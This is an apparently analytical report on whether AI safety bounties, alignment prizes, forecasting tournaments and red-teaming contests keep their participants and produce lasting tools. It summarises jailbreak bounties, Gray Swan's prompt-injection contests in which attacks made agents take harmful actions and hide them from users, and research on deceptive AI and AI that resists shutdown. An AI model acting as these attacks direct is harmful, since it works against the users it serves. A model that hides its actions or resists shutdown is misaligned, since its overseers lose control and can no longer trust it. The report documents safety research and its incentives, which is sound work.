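Most of the lasting benefit appears to go to the companies. They keep the attacks, the improved filters and a list of proven testers they can call on again. OpenAI began its GPT-5.5 round by inviting people from such a list. Anthropic counts its jailbreak bounty among its safeguards, alongside automated monitoring and contractors who watch public forums for new attacks. Treating a bounty as a safeguard is reasonable, but it gives a company little reason to ask whether participants would keep testing models without the bounty.

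Some of the work leaves almost nothing behind for anyone. A researcher may spend weeks on an attack that falls below the reproducibility threshold, or on a model that the company then removes from the programme. OpenAI ended testing of GPT-5.5 on 27 July 2026, less than three weeks after it announced the permanent programme. Researchers might be able to apply their experience to the next model, but an unfinished attack on GPT-5.5 could no longer earn anything.

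The wider field gets Anthropic's published method and test results. It also gets the participants and what they have learned, which may be more valuable. At least 339 people worked on Anthropic's filters in 2025, and some of them may now test models elsewhere, but only the companies have the records to find out. The June 2026 post urges companies to study whether their bounties help at all. They could start with an inexpensive follow-up survey of everyone who took part, including those who won nothing.

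## Do AI safety prizes bring in new researchers or pay those already at work?

Prizes for alignment research leave a more public record than company bounties do, because organisers usually name the winners and the winners usually publish their entries. Anyone can look up what a winner was doing before the prize and what they did next. A prize may recruit someone who would otherwise have worked on something else, speed up work a researcher was already planning, or reward work the researcher would have finished anyway. Only recruiting adds a person to the field directly, although rewards for finished work could later attract people who expect more prize money.

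### Four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize

The AI Alignment Prize ran four times between 2017 and 2019 under similar rules, so it is the best example of what happens when a sponsor repeats a safety prize. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, funded it, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev handled the results. People could enter technical, philosophical or strategic ideas, and a blog post was enough. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) declared the first round a success.

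| Round | Entries | Entries per month | Total paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2017 | 40 | about 21 | $15,000 | $375 |
| January–April 2018 | 37 | about 15 | $15,000 | $405 |
| April–June 2018 | 12 | about 5 | $10,000 | $833 |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | about 2 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The average reward rose as entries fell, partly because a similar sum was divided among fewer entries. Entrants could not know the average in advance, but they did know the minimum prize pool, which was $5,000 in the first round and $10,000 in each later round. The number of entries dropped by three quarters despite this increase.

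The monthly rate fell further, by about 91%, because the last round was more than twice as long as any other. The organisers had extended it in case two and a half months was too short (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018). The counts aren't perfectly consistent, because the 12 in the third round are people rather than entries, and the fourth round allowed only one submission per person. But the organisers had already treated four posts by one researcher as a single entry, so the change in counting probably explains little of the drop.

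Slepnev attributed the early turnout to novelty and had no good ideas for making the prize grow again. Slepnev also thought the prize had too little prestige and lost more each time entries fell. One entrant suggested that about 30 newcomers had tried once and given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they thought they could produce. That number is only the drop in turnout between the first and last rounds, so using it to support the explanation is circular. Judging also took time, which the organisers considered a bigger burden than the prize money.

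The timing gives the discouragement theory some support, since the steepest fall in entries, from 37 to 12, came right after a 67-page academic paper won first prize. But people may also have run out of material. Scott Garrabrant, who won the first round, had kept his winning post in a drafts folder for months, with about a fifth of it written. If many entrants had a draft like that, the first two rounds would have used up ideas that had taken years to accumulate.

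Some readers thought the organisers had given up too early. One argued that a year is too short, because capable outsiders will spend months learning a subject only once they believe the money will keep coming. This reader thought a sponsor should promise in advance to repeat the prize for a good while, so that people can start on ideas that take six months to develop. The AI Alignment Prize's organisers never tried this, since they announced each round only after the previous one had closed. Another reader expected entries to level off even without a promise, because fewer rivals mean better odds of winning. Four of the ten entries in the last round won something, compared with six of 40 in the first, but turnout had not recovered.

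### Paying people who were already in the field

Most of the money went to people already established in AI safety. Of the $30,000 paid in the first two rounds, $5,000 went to winners the organisers listed as unaffiliated, and the rest went to people at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, both at MIRI, won in three rounds each, and Alexander Turner, a student, won in two. Prizes these three won, alone or with a co-author, came to $38,000 of the $60,000 total.

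In the comments on the second-round results (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018), a reader objected that Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter had already been working on their 67-page paper, so the prize had not caused it. Christiano replied that people who do good alignment work should have plenty of money, whether or not a particular payment caused the work. If judges rewarded only work that the prize had caused, every winner would have to make it look as though the prize had caused theirs.

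This is a good reason to keep the question out of the judging, but an organiser could still ask entrants on the entry form when the work began and what they would otherwise have done. The organiser could keep the answers from the judges, so that exaggerating would not help anyone win a prize.

The best evidence that prizes speed work up comes from two of the MIRI winners. Garrabrant's first-round post classified the ways a target can go wrong when someone optimises for it. Garrabrant said the post would probably have stayed unfinished without the prize, and that writing it led to further public posts. Kosoy won the third round with an essay setting out a research agenda, and said that without the prize it would probably not exist, or would have come much later. Kosoy was usually reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems, but felt that a less formal piece would suit this contest.

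Neither researcher was new to the field, but if their accounts are right, prizes of $5,000 and $7,500 got them to write down ideas that other people could then use. Both accounts are specific about what held the work back, which makes them more believable than ordinary thanks to a sponsor. Garrabrant was still entering at the time, so that account can't show that the habit of publishing would have lasted without the contest.

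There are fewer signs of recruiting. One amateur wrote after the first round that the prize had prompted some real effort on alignment, not because of the money but because it gave the impression that serious researchers wanted amateurs' help. Turner was probably on the way into the field already. Turner was researching the design of molecules when the third round opened, and developed the winning idea in spare time, at perhaps five to ten hours a week, but did so partly for an application to an AI safety research centre at Berkeley.

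Comments like these persuaded Slepnev that a prize for the best work was the wrong tool for beginners, who need small, gradual rewards, and that subsidizing study and mentoring might do more. Turner suggested surveying applicants, since others might have experienced the prize differently. Mowshowitz offered to write up the lessons of the prize within a month, but readers later complained that they couldn't find the post.

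### A contest designed to teach a problem

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, ran a contest that avoided some of these difficulties. Its subject was a problem called Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK). Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault, where a robber, or the AI itself, might tamper with the cameras. The problem is to train the AI to report what really happened to the diamond, but ordinary training might equally well teach it to report what a person watching the cameras would believe.

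*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offered $5,000 for proposing a training method that ARC's researchers would need a new counterexample to defeat. They had already described situations in which every method they could think of would fail, and a proposal had to survive all of these. The most promising new ideas could earn up to $50,000. ARC judged entries against a fixed standard, not against one another, so a professional's polished entry didn't reduce a beginner's chances. Entrants could send in a rough outline and hear whether it was likely to qualify. ARC gave prizes even for ideas its staff had already considered, because a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

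The contest drew 197 proposals, probably from fewer than 197 people. *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that the first 30 proposals came from 25 people. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. Several entries contained perspectives or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most took approaches its staff had already explored. The contest therefore bought only modest progress on the problem itself, and the case for spending $274,000 depends heavily on what the entrants did next.

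Beginners in machine learning could reach the contest's standard. Holden Karnofsky, who had never written machine-learning code, submitted proposals that would have earned $15,000 if ARC's board members had been eligible. A board member is hardly new to AI safety, though, and several winners were not new either. Abram Demski and John Maxwell had both won money from the AI Alignment Prize about four years earlier. ARC also rewarded finished work, giving $11,000 to four people, including Maxwell, for proposals they had made before the contest opened.

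### Winners who changed fields

Sam Marks is the clearest candidate for someone the contest drew into AI safety. Marks won $20,000, the contest's largest award, while studying for a doctorate in pure mathematics at Harvard, which ended in May 2023, according to the personal page *Samuel Marks*. The earliest alignment posts on Marks's list of posts, *Sam Marks*, date from April 2022, two months after the contest closed, and one is about ELK. That summer Marks joined MATS, a programme that pairs people new to AI safety with experienced mentors. After a postdoc in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, Marks went to Anthropic and now leads its Cognitive Oversight team, which MATS's *Sam Marks* describes as working on honesty and on auditing models.

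Adam Jermyn, who won a prize with Nicholas Schiefer, came from astrophysics. Jermyn studied the evolution of stars on a fellowship from 2019 to 2022, then did independent research on AI safety, according to the Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D*. The Hertz Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, PhD* lists Jermyn as a current member of technical staff at Anthropic.

A third winner, Hoagy Cunningham, apparently kept working on the contest entry. In *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts*, an entrant accepts ARC's main objection to the original proposal but develops the idea further. Jermyn's list of posts, *Adam Jermyn*, includes a March 2025 paper on auditing language models for hidden objectives, whose authors include Marks, Jermyn and Cunningham. Three years after the contest, the three winners were working together on the closely related question of how to find out what a model's outputs don't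 reveal.

Marks and Jermyn both worked in another science before the prize and in AI safety soon afterwards, which fits well with the prize having recruited them. But someone who spends part of January devising ways to make a hypothetical AI tell the truth is probably already considering a change of field. Marks also had a summer of mentoring at MATS, which may have mattered more than the prize, though the prize may have helped Marks get it. ARC's list has about 30 named winners, so three successes chosen because they are easy to trace can't show what share of winners the prize brought into the field.

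The careers of the earlier AI Alignment Prize winners are even less informative, because so many were already professionals. Ryan Carey won $2,500 in the last round for work on corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. More than four years later, in 2023, Carey was about to present a conference paper on a related subject, according to a comment under *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (Akash, 2023). But a researcher who was already working on the subject might well have continued without the prize.

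ARC's contest would allow a better test, like the comparison between narrow winners and narrow losers at the mathematics olympiad. ARC admitted that its judges had made many fuzzy decisions, had applied slightly inconsistent standards in the two halves of the contest, and had no doubt made plenty of mistakes. Chance therefore partly decided who received a prize and who received an honourable mention, so a researcher could compare how many people in each group now work on AI safety. With only 56 awards, the gap would have to be roughly 25 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

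### Later contests

The AI Alignment Awards, which opened in late 2022, also aimed at people outside the field. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* describes prizes of up to $100,000 for anyone who could make progress on either of two problems. The first, goal misgeneralisation, occurs when an AI stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The second, the shutdown problem, is to design an AI that pursues its goals well but neither resists nor tries to cause its own shutdown. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, contributed $75,000 for the shutdown contest.

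*Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* reports 118 submissions and about $66,000 in prizes. The judges' comments are the nearest thing to a published evaluation, and they suggest that the prizes partly rewarded entrants' promise as researchers. The judge John Wentworth called Thane Ruthenis's proposal not particularly promising, but it won $11,000 because it demonstrated an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. Encouraging beginners would be a sensible reason to reward promise, but Ruthenis had already won an ELK prize.

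The largest award, $16,000, went to Elliott Thornley for theorems about the shutdown problem and a proposed solution, which Thornley intended to keep investigating. A $6,000 prize went to a research paper that used language models to generate 154 datasets for testing other models. A team is unlikely to do that much work for a chance at $6,000, so the prize most likely rewarded research that would have happened anyway. One of the paper's four authors had advised the contest, and the organisers divided the money among the other three.

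In 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran the AI Worldviews Contest, which asked for essays that might change the funder's views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 submissions and six prizes totaling $225,000.

| Contest | Entries | Total paid | Paid per entry |
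|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, four rounds | 99 | $60,000 | about $610 |
| ELK, 2022 | 197 | $274,000 | about $1,390 |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–2023 | 118 | about $66,000 | about $560 |
| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | 135 | $225,000 | about $1,670 |

Larger prizes did not reliably attract many more entries. The Worldviews Contest paid more than three times as much as the AI Alignment Awards but drew only 14% more submissions, though a persuasive essay on the future of AI may take longer to write than an idea about one technical problem. Low turnout matters less to a sponsor who wants a few excellent arguments than to one who wants new researchers.

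The Worldviews Contest achieved little by its own standard. Schukraft told a reader that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". Most were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were, which is natural when a funder asks for challenges to its own opinions. The essays may have influenced other people, and Schukraft pointed out that a clear argument can be useful even to readers who reject its conclusion. Open Philanthropy said the best recent challenge to its views came from outside the contest, and it gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a study of the institute's 2022 tournament. The tournament had ended before the contest began, and the institute already had $6.3 million in recommended grants, so the payment couldn't have caused that work. It may still have encouraged others to think that they can earn money by criticising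 a funder.

Prizes have continued to reward finished work. The American Philosophical Association gave Raphaël Millière a 2025 prize for early-career researchers for a published paper arguing that current training can leave language models with only superficial alignment (Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, *Associate Professor Raphaël Millière awarded APA AI2050 Prize for Early Career Researchers*). Millière already held a university post. Such a prize may still help keep a young philosopher working on the subject, or make the subject look respectable to others. Slepnev thought the AI Alignment Prize had lacked that prestige.

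Contests to find flaws in models still attract far more entries than any of these research prizes did. OpenAI's 2025 red-teaming challenge for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, drew more than 600 submissions, according to Durner, one of the participants. Fifteen teams of prize winners and honourable mentions later presented their results. Durner's talk included small updates made after the competition closed, so at least one entrant kept working for a while, though Durner also had a presentation to prepare for an audience from the leading AI companies.

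## Do forecasting tournaments keep their forecasters and methods?

Forecasting tournaments depend more on keeping people than jailbreak contests or essay prizes do. Organisers can't tell who is accurate until the outcomes of dozens of events are known, and then they want the accurate forecasters back. The best record of whether people return comes from a tournament funded from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, in which five university teams competed to predict world events. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that the tournament recruited more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions.

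### How the scoring works

Organisers commonly score forecasts with the Brier score, which for a yes/no question is (probability − outcome)². The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. For example, a forecast of a 75% chance that a government will fall by June scores (0.75 − 1)², or 0.0625, if it falls and (0.75 − 0)², or 0.5625, if it survives. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

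Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 75% and reports it can expect an average score of 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625, or about 0.19. Reporting 100% instead would worsen the expected score to 0.25. IARPA's tournament used an older version that adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score for a yes/no question.

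### Who stayed while IARPA was paying

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that 2,246 people started the project's first season and 7% dropped out. The second season started with 1,648 people, and 3% dropped out. Returning forecasters made up 86% of the second group, which works out to about 1,400 people, or 63% of the first season's starters. In Gray Swan's contests, by comparison, at most about 23% of the spring 2025 entrants came back that autumn.

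The comparison makes retention among the forecasters look better than it should, because the team had screened them. To enter, they needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of tests. The drop-out figures exclude anyone who lost interest during those tests.

Unlike a contest prize, the pay also didn't depend on accuracy. Everyone who forecast at least 25 questions received $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, and people who returned got another $100. The average participant answered 65 questions in the second season, so a returning forecaster who answered that many earned about $5.40 per question. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, even calls them unpaid volunteers. A small, certain payment may keep people better than a slim chance of a large one. But the team's experiments can't show how much the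 money mattered, because they randomly varied training and teamwork while paying everyone on the same terms.

After the first season, the team picked the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in five elite groups of 12. In the second season, they each answered 95 questions and made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 61 questions and 1.6 predictions per question for members of ordinary groups. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate two years in a row. If their first-year scores had been luck, they should have slipped back towards the average.

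Kokotajlo, drawing on a book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Among all forecasters, the correlation between accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65, so the earlier year accounted for roughly 42% of the variation in the later one. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, also found that skill was surprisingly consistent among 743 people over two years. Some of the superforecasters' consistency probably came from working with one another, so a tournament that identified its best people and then disbanded them might have kept less of their skill.

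### What outlived the tournament

Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of the project, sells forecasts to governments and businesses. Its *Superforecasters: A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021) claims that many of the original superforecasters still worked for it as professionals six years after the tournament ended. "Many" is vague, and the company has an interest in the claim. But other researchers have also been able to recruit from this pool, including the Forecasting Research Institute, which recruited 80 superforecasters for its own tournament in 2022.

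Some of those 80 may have earned the title after 2015. Even if all of them came from IARPA's tournament, they would be only 0.3% of its 25,000 recruits. As in red-teaming, most participants mattered mainly because the organisers had to search through them to find the skilled few. Still, the case that the tournament caused the careers that followed is stronger than for most contests, because its scores were the evidence that these people had the skill. Paying clients then gave them a reason to continue.

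The training methods have taken much less effort to keep. The project's training module took less than an hour, and Kokotajlo reports that it improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over the four years. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for common biases. Mellers and colleagues found that the benefit lasted through seasons of eight to ten months. In 2019 Kokotajlo recommended the same practices to AI Impacts, a research group that tries to predict when advanced AI will arrive.

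Researchers also kept using the tournament's data. Kokotajlo cites a 2018 analysis that rounded the superforecasters' probabilities to test whether their fine distinctions were informative. The analysis found that rounding reduced accuracy, although readers later disputed how coarse the rounding had to be to have this effect. IARPA returned to forecasting in 2017 with the Hybrid Forecasting Competition among three research groups, according to *Forecasting Forecaster Accuracy*.

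Decisions that depended on the forecasts are harder to find. The questions resembled those that intelligence agencies give their own analysts, and Good Judgment says superforecasters were over 30% more accurate than analysts with access to classified information. That would be a good reason for an agency to use them, but it doesn't show that any official acted differently because of a forecast. IARPA wanted to find better forecasting methods, which it could do without changing any policy.

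### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament applied the IARPA approach to much longer-range questions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes 80 superforecasters and 89 experts who spent four months forecasting the chances of catastrophe from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other causes. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score forecasts about 2100, so they rewarded participants for explanations that made others' forecasts more accurate, as well as for their own accuracy.

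Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither side's explanations had materially changed the other's views, and the experts remained more worried, especially about AI. Fatigue may have contributed. One participant recalled that people had been forecasting for months by the time the two groups met, and that nobody had to post in the forum at that stage. People can therefore stop contributing much without dropping out, so a drop-out rate alone would have overstated how well the tournament retained them.

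The forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

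| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If an event happens, a 2.3% forecast of it has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts' 8.6% forecast scores 0.84. Both are much worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by answering 50%.

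Four related questions are a small sample, and the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts across all 38. But individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The superforecasters, who had become trusted on elections and wars through IARPA's tournament, had no evident advantage on AI. They may provide lasting capacity for forecasting in general but be of little use for AI safety.

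Open Philanthropy gave the institute a $75,000 prize alongside its AI Worldviews Contest, which shows that at least one funder took the forecasts seriously, but not that it made different grants afterwards. Participants' accuracy so far also does little to help a funder decide whose forecasts of catastrophe to believe, because the institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk.

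### What kept the institute going

In December 2022, less than two months after the forecasting ended, Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million in grants for three years of future research. It had not funded the tournament itself. The grants averaged $2.1 million a year, so the later prize would have covered about 13 days of research at that rate.

Grants of that size, rather than prize money, must have paid most of the staff. The tournament may still have helped the institute win them, since the institute had just shown that it could get 169 busy people to forecast for four months. But Open Philanthropy might have funded it anyway because of Tetlock's earlier work. The grants' three-year term ended around the end of 2025 and the institute was still publishing in mid-2026, so it had probably found more money or made the grants last longer.

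The institute had planned to repeat the tournament. Its main recurring study of AI is now the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public a new set of questions every month or two. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. By mid-2026 the panel had reached its ninth wave, which covered catastrophic risks, cybercrime and government limits on AI models (Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*).

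Retention affects a panel's results as well as the organisation's future. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that in the eighth wave the institute repeated, for the first time, a question from the first wave, about AI's effect on society by 2040. If the sceptics had stopped answering in the meantime, the average would have shifted even if nobody had changed their mind. Comparing only people who answered both times would avoid this, and counting them would measure retention directly, which total turnout in each wave can't do.

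In the panel's second wave, 97 of the experts were research staff at policy think tanks. They may use the forecasts when they advise decision-makers, but answering the survey doesn't mean they will act on its results.

### A small core at Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus holds regular tournaments for people and for bots, programs that forecast on their own. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), its Metaculus Cup for people had 551 entrants in summer 2025, 539 that autumn and 1,130 in spring 2026. Turnout roughly doubled, but the number who answered more than three quarters of the questions stayed about the same, at 51, 42 and 54. These counts don't show whether the same people returned each time or newcomers replaced those who left.

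The bot tournaments have grown as well. In late 2024, Metaculus had 44 bots competing for $30,000. By spring 2026 it had 111 outside bots competing for $50,000 (Metaculus, 2026), although some makers entered more than one. The larger prize pool may explain some of the growth, and better AI models may explain some by making a good bot easier to build.

There is no evidence yet of what would happen without the prize money, because the tournaments now run continuously. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a $50,000 tournament every four months and a $1,000 one every two weeks, with about $175,000 in prizes a year. Metaculus picks a team of ten professional forecasters to compete against the bots each season. It published their scores for spring 2026 without their names, so outsiders can't check how many had competed before. The forecasts seem to be a by-product, since the main purpose is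 to measure how good the bots are.

### Programs catch up with people

The bots have improved quickly. Metaculus compares a team of the best bots with its professionals on a scale where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. The 95% confidence interval for the second score is −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference between the teams was not statistically significant. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. But the bots in that tournament ran on models such as GPT-5.1, and AI companies have since released stronger ones.

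The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems had matched superforecasters on the institute's own test. ForecastBench combines questions about data series, such as share prices, with questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. Nine months earlier, the best model had been clearly behind, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*).

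Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this was not a live contest, because the superforecasters made their predictions in a single round in 2024 and the institute estimates statistically how they would do on today's questions. The company sells human forecasts, so its objection is unsurprising, but the institute lists the same problem among its caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

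The market questions may also be a weaker test than they look. Forecasters see the market's current price before they answer, and Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of 527 human and AI entries reliably beat that price. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Someone who copied the price would have done about as well as either, so a tie between them on these questions doesn't prove that they have equal judgment.

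Even with these doubts, a trained pool of human forecasters is worth less than it was in 2015. A client with hundreds of short-range questions can now get answers of similar quality from an AI program in minutes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a few top forecasters were no longer confident of beating the bots.

The pool of human forecasters still has some uses. Researchers need people to forecast alongside the programs, because a human benchmark from 2024 becomes less reliable every month. Good Judgment argues that the best forecasts will come from superforecasters and AI together. That is plausible if people and programs make different mistakes, since averaging their forecasts would cancel some of them out. It stops being true once the human forecasts add more error than they remove. In the spring tournament, Metaculus found that adding weaker bots to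 a strong team made it less accurate, and adding weaker people could have the same effect.

The methods may outlast the demand for human forecasters. Metaculus prompts its own bots to work out what would happen if nothing changed, and to give that outcome extra weight because the world usually changes slowly. The Good Judgment Project similarly taught its volunteers to start with how often such events had happened in the past. Many bots also combine several forecasts into one, as the project did with its volunteers' predictions.

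## Are the tools and data from contests still used afterwards?

Forecasting methods are easy to keep using because people can learn them in an hour. The tools and data from other contests need more work before anyone else can use them. Someone has to remove duplicate entries, judge the rest, select the useful ones and decide how much to publish. Someone then has to keep the product working as AI models change, often after the prize money has run out.

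### From attacks to a benchmark

Gray Swan has twice turned contest entries into a benchmark. Its spring 2025 contest produced about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 made an AI agent break its rules. Zou and colleagues used a language model to filter the successes by stricter criteria, then took up to five for each pairing of a tested model with a forbidden action. The resulting Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark has 4,700 attacks, less than 8% of the successes.

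For the late-2025 contest, Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing a digital fingerprint of each text, which catches exact copies but misses copies with even one word changed. In most scenarios, a program then checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply had kept the attack hidden from the user. From the 8,648 successful attacks that remained, the team took up to nine for each pairing of a model with a scenario, to keep the easiest targets from dominating the set. This left 2,679 attacks.

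Gray Swan has kept nearly all of this material private. Zou and colleagues planned a private leaderboard for the 4,700 attacks, partly to prevent misuse and partly because a developer could train a model to resist those attacks without making it safer against new ones. Gray Swan published 95 of the 2,679 later attacks. All 95 worked on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, but none worked on any closed model in the contest.

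Gray Swan also published the code for running and scoring the scenarios, so researchers can test their own attacks, and it offers to run the full benchmark on request. The AI companies that took part get the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, and the British and American government institutes get all the attacks. The secrecy is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking the quality of the hidden attacks. As with company bounties, sponsors get most of the lasting benefit.

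### Why attack data ages

Attacks lose value as developers release new models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the 2,679 attacks, 45% worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model, since up to 369 of the attacks were included because they had already worked on it. But even if all 369 had worked again, about 36% of the others would have worked too, so most of the gap probably reflects a real improvement.

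Developers receive the data partly to fix the weaknesses it reveals, and the attacks become obsolete sooner if they do. A single success is also unreliable evidence, because many attacks that had beaten a model failed when the team ran them against it a second time.

Attacks that work on the strongest models should stay useful for longest. The benchmark's 44 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, whereas none of the attacks found on Qwen worked on Opus 4.5. The 95 attacks that Gray Swan made public were found on Qwen and had already failed on every closed model, so they were out of date as a test of the leading models when they were released.

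Gray Swan keeps its benchmark current by repeating the contest with new scenarios and newer models, but this lasts only as long as sponsors pay for more rounds. The code that simulates an agent's inbox or software project should need replacing less often, because researchers can add new attacks to it.

### Who still uses the attacks

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company still using a benchmark from a contest. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, included results on ART, more than a year after the contest that produced it. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 used an internal test of known attacks, Meta used a different benchmark, AgentDojo, and Google published no prompt-injection benchmark results for its Gemini 3 models. ART was therefore still in use, but hadn't become a common standard.

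A benchmark stays useful while models still get different scores on it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark, where strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Rival models had rates as high as 92%. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate within 100 attempts would be above 99%, so Opus 4.5 evidently resisted some attacks however often the testers repeated them. This leaves room to measure both better and worse models.

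Contest attacks are also used as training material. Gray Swan has trained an automated attacker called Shade partly on techniques from its contests, and Reflection AI paid for Shade to test its Beam model in 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Shade made up to 200 attempts at each scenario. An automated attacker can adapt when a model blocks its first attempt, so it should stay useful longer than a fixed list of attacks. But Gray Swan had trained Shade's prompt-injection attacker against Claude models, and the report advises caution in using the attacker's results to compare models.

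### Contests that asked for benchmarks

Some sponsors skip the conversion step and ask entrants for a finished test. In 2022, for example, the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, since such tasks might reveal problems that would grow as AI improved. The judges awarded third prizes to eleven tasks and gave no first or second prizes.

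Larger models soon overturned many of the findings. Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, tested models trained with five times as much computing power as those in the contest. Performance still fell with size on only four of the eleven tasks, while on six it fell and then recovered. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 used one of the winning tasks, in which a model judges whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, and GPT-4 also reversed the trend. Researchers did use the tasks after the contest, but mostly to show that the original pattern didn't hold.

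SafeBench, a contest run by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, awarded $250,000 for safety benchmarks in 2025. AgentDojo, the test that Meta used, was one of the top winners. Reflection AI adapted it for Beam in 2026 and kept its tasks, tools, scoring and standard attack, which is a fixed message written as if it came from the user. In 949 trials per model, the attack never worked on Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but it worked 43.4% of the time on Inkling 1T, another open-weight model. The attack can still show that a model is vulnerable, but it can't rank models that resist it every time.

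AgentDojo was presented at a conference in 2024, before it won a SafeBench prize, so the prize probably rewarded a useful benchmark more than it created one. Cybench, another SafeBench winner, tests models on staged hacking challenges. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that the best models were rapidly outpacing such tests by July 2026. A prize paid once, on completion, gives the winners no money to write harder tasks.

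### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of whether contest software stays in use is the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Teams built AI systems that work without human help to find and repair flaws in open-source software, which is code that anyone may read, use and change. Hospitals, power companies and banks depend on open-source software, but volunteers maintain much of it.

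DARPA paid teams at several stages instead of only at the end. Trail of Bits, a security company, was one of seven small businesses that received $1 million each to build an entry (Trail of Bits, 2024). The seven best teams in the semifinal then won $2 million each (DARPA, 2024), and the top three in the final shared $8.5 million.

| When | Payment |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | $1 million to each of seven small businesses |
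| August 2024 | $2 million to each of seven finalists |
| August 2025 | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million to the top three |
| August 2025 to March 2026 | $830,000 for finding and fixing flaws in real software |

The payments total about $30 million. Even the second-place team, Trail of Bits, had won $6 million by the end of the final, enough to pay staff for a long project.

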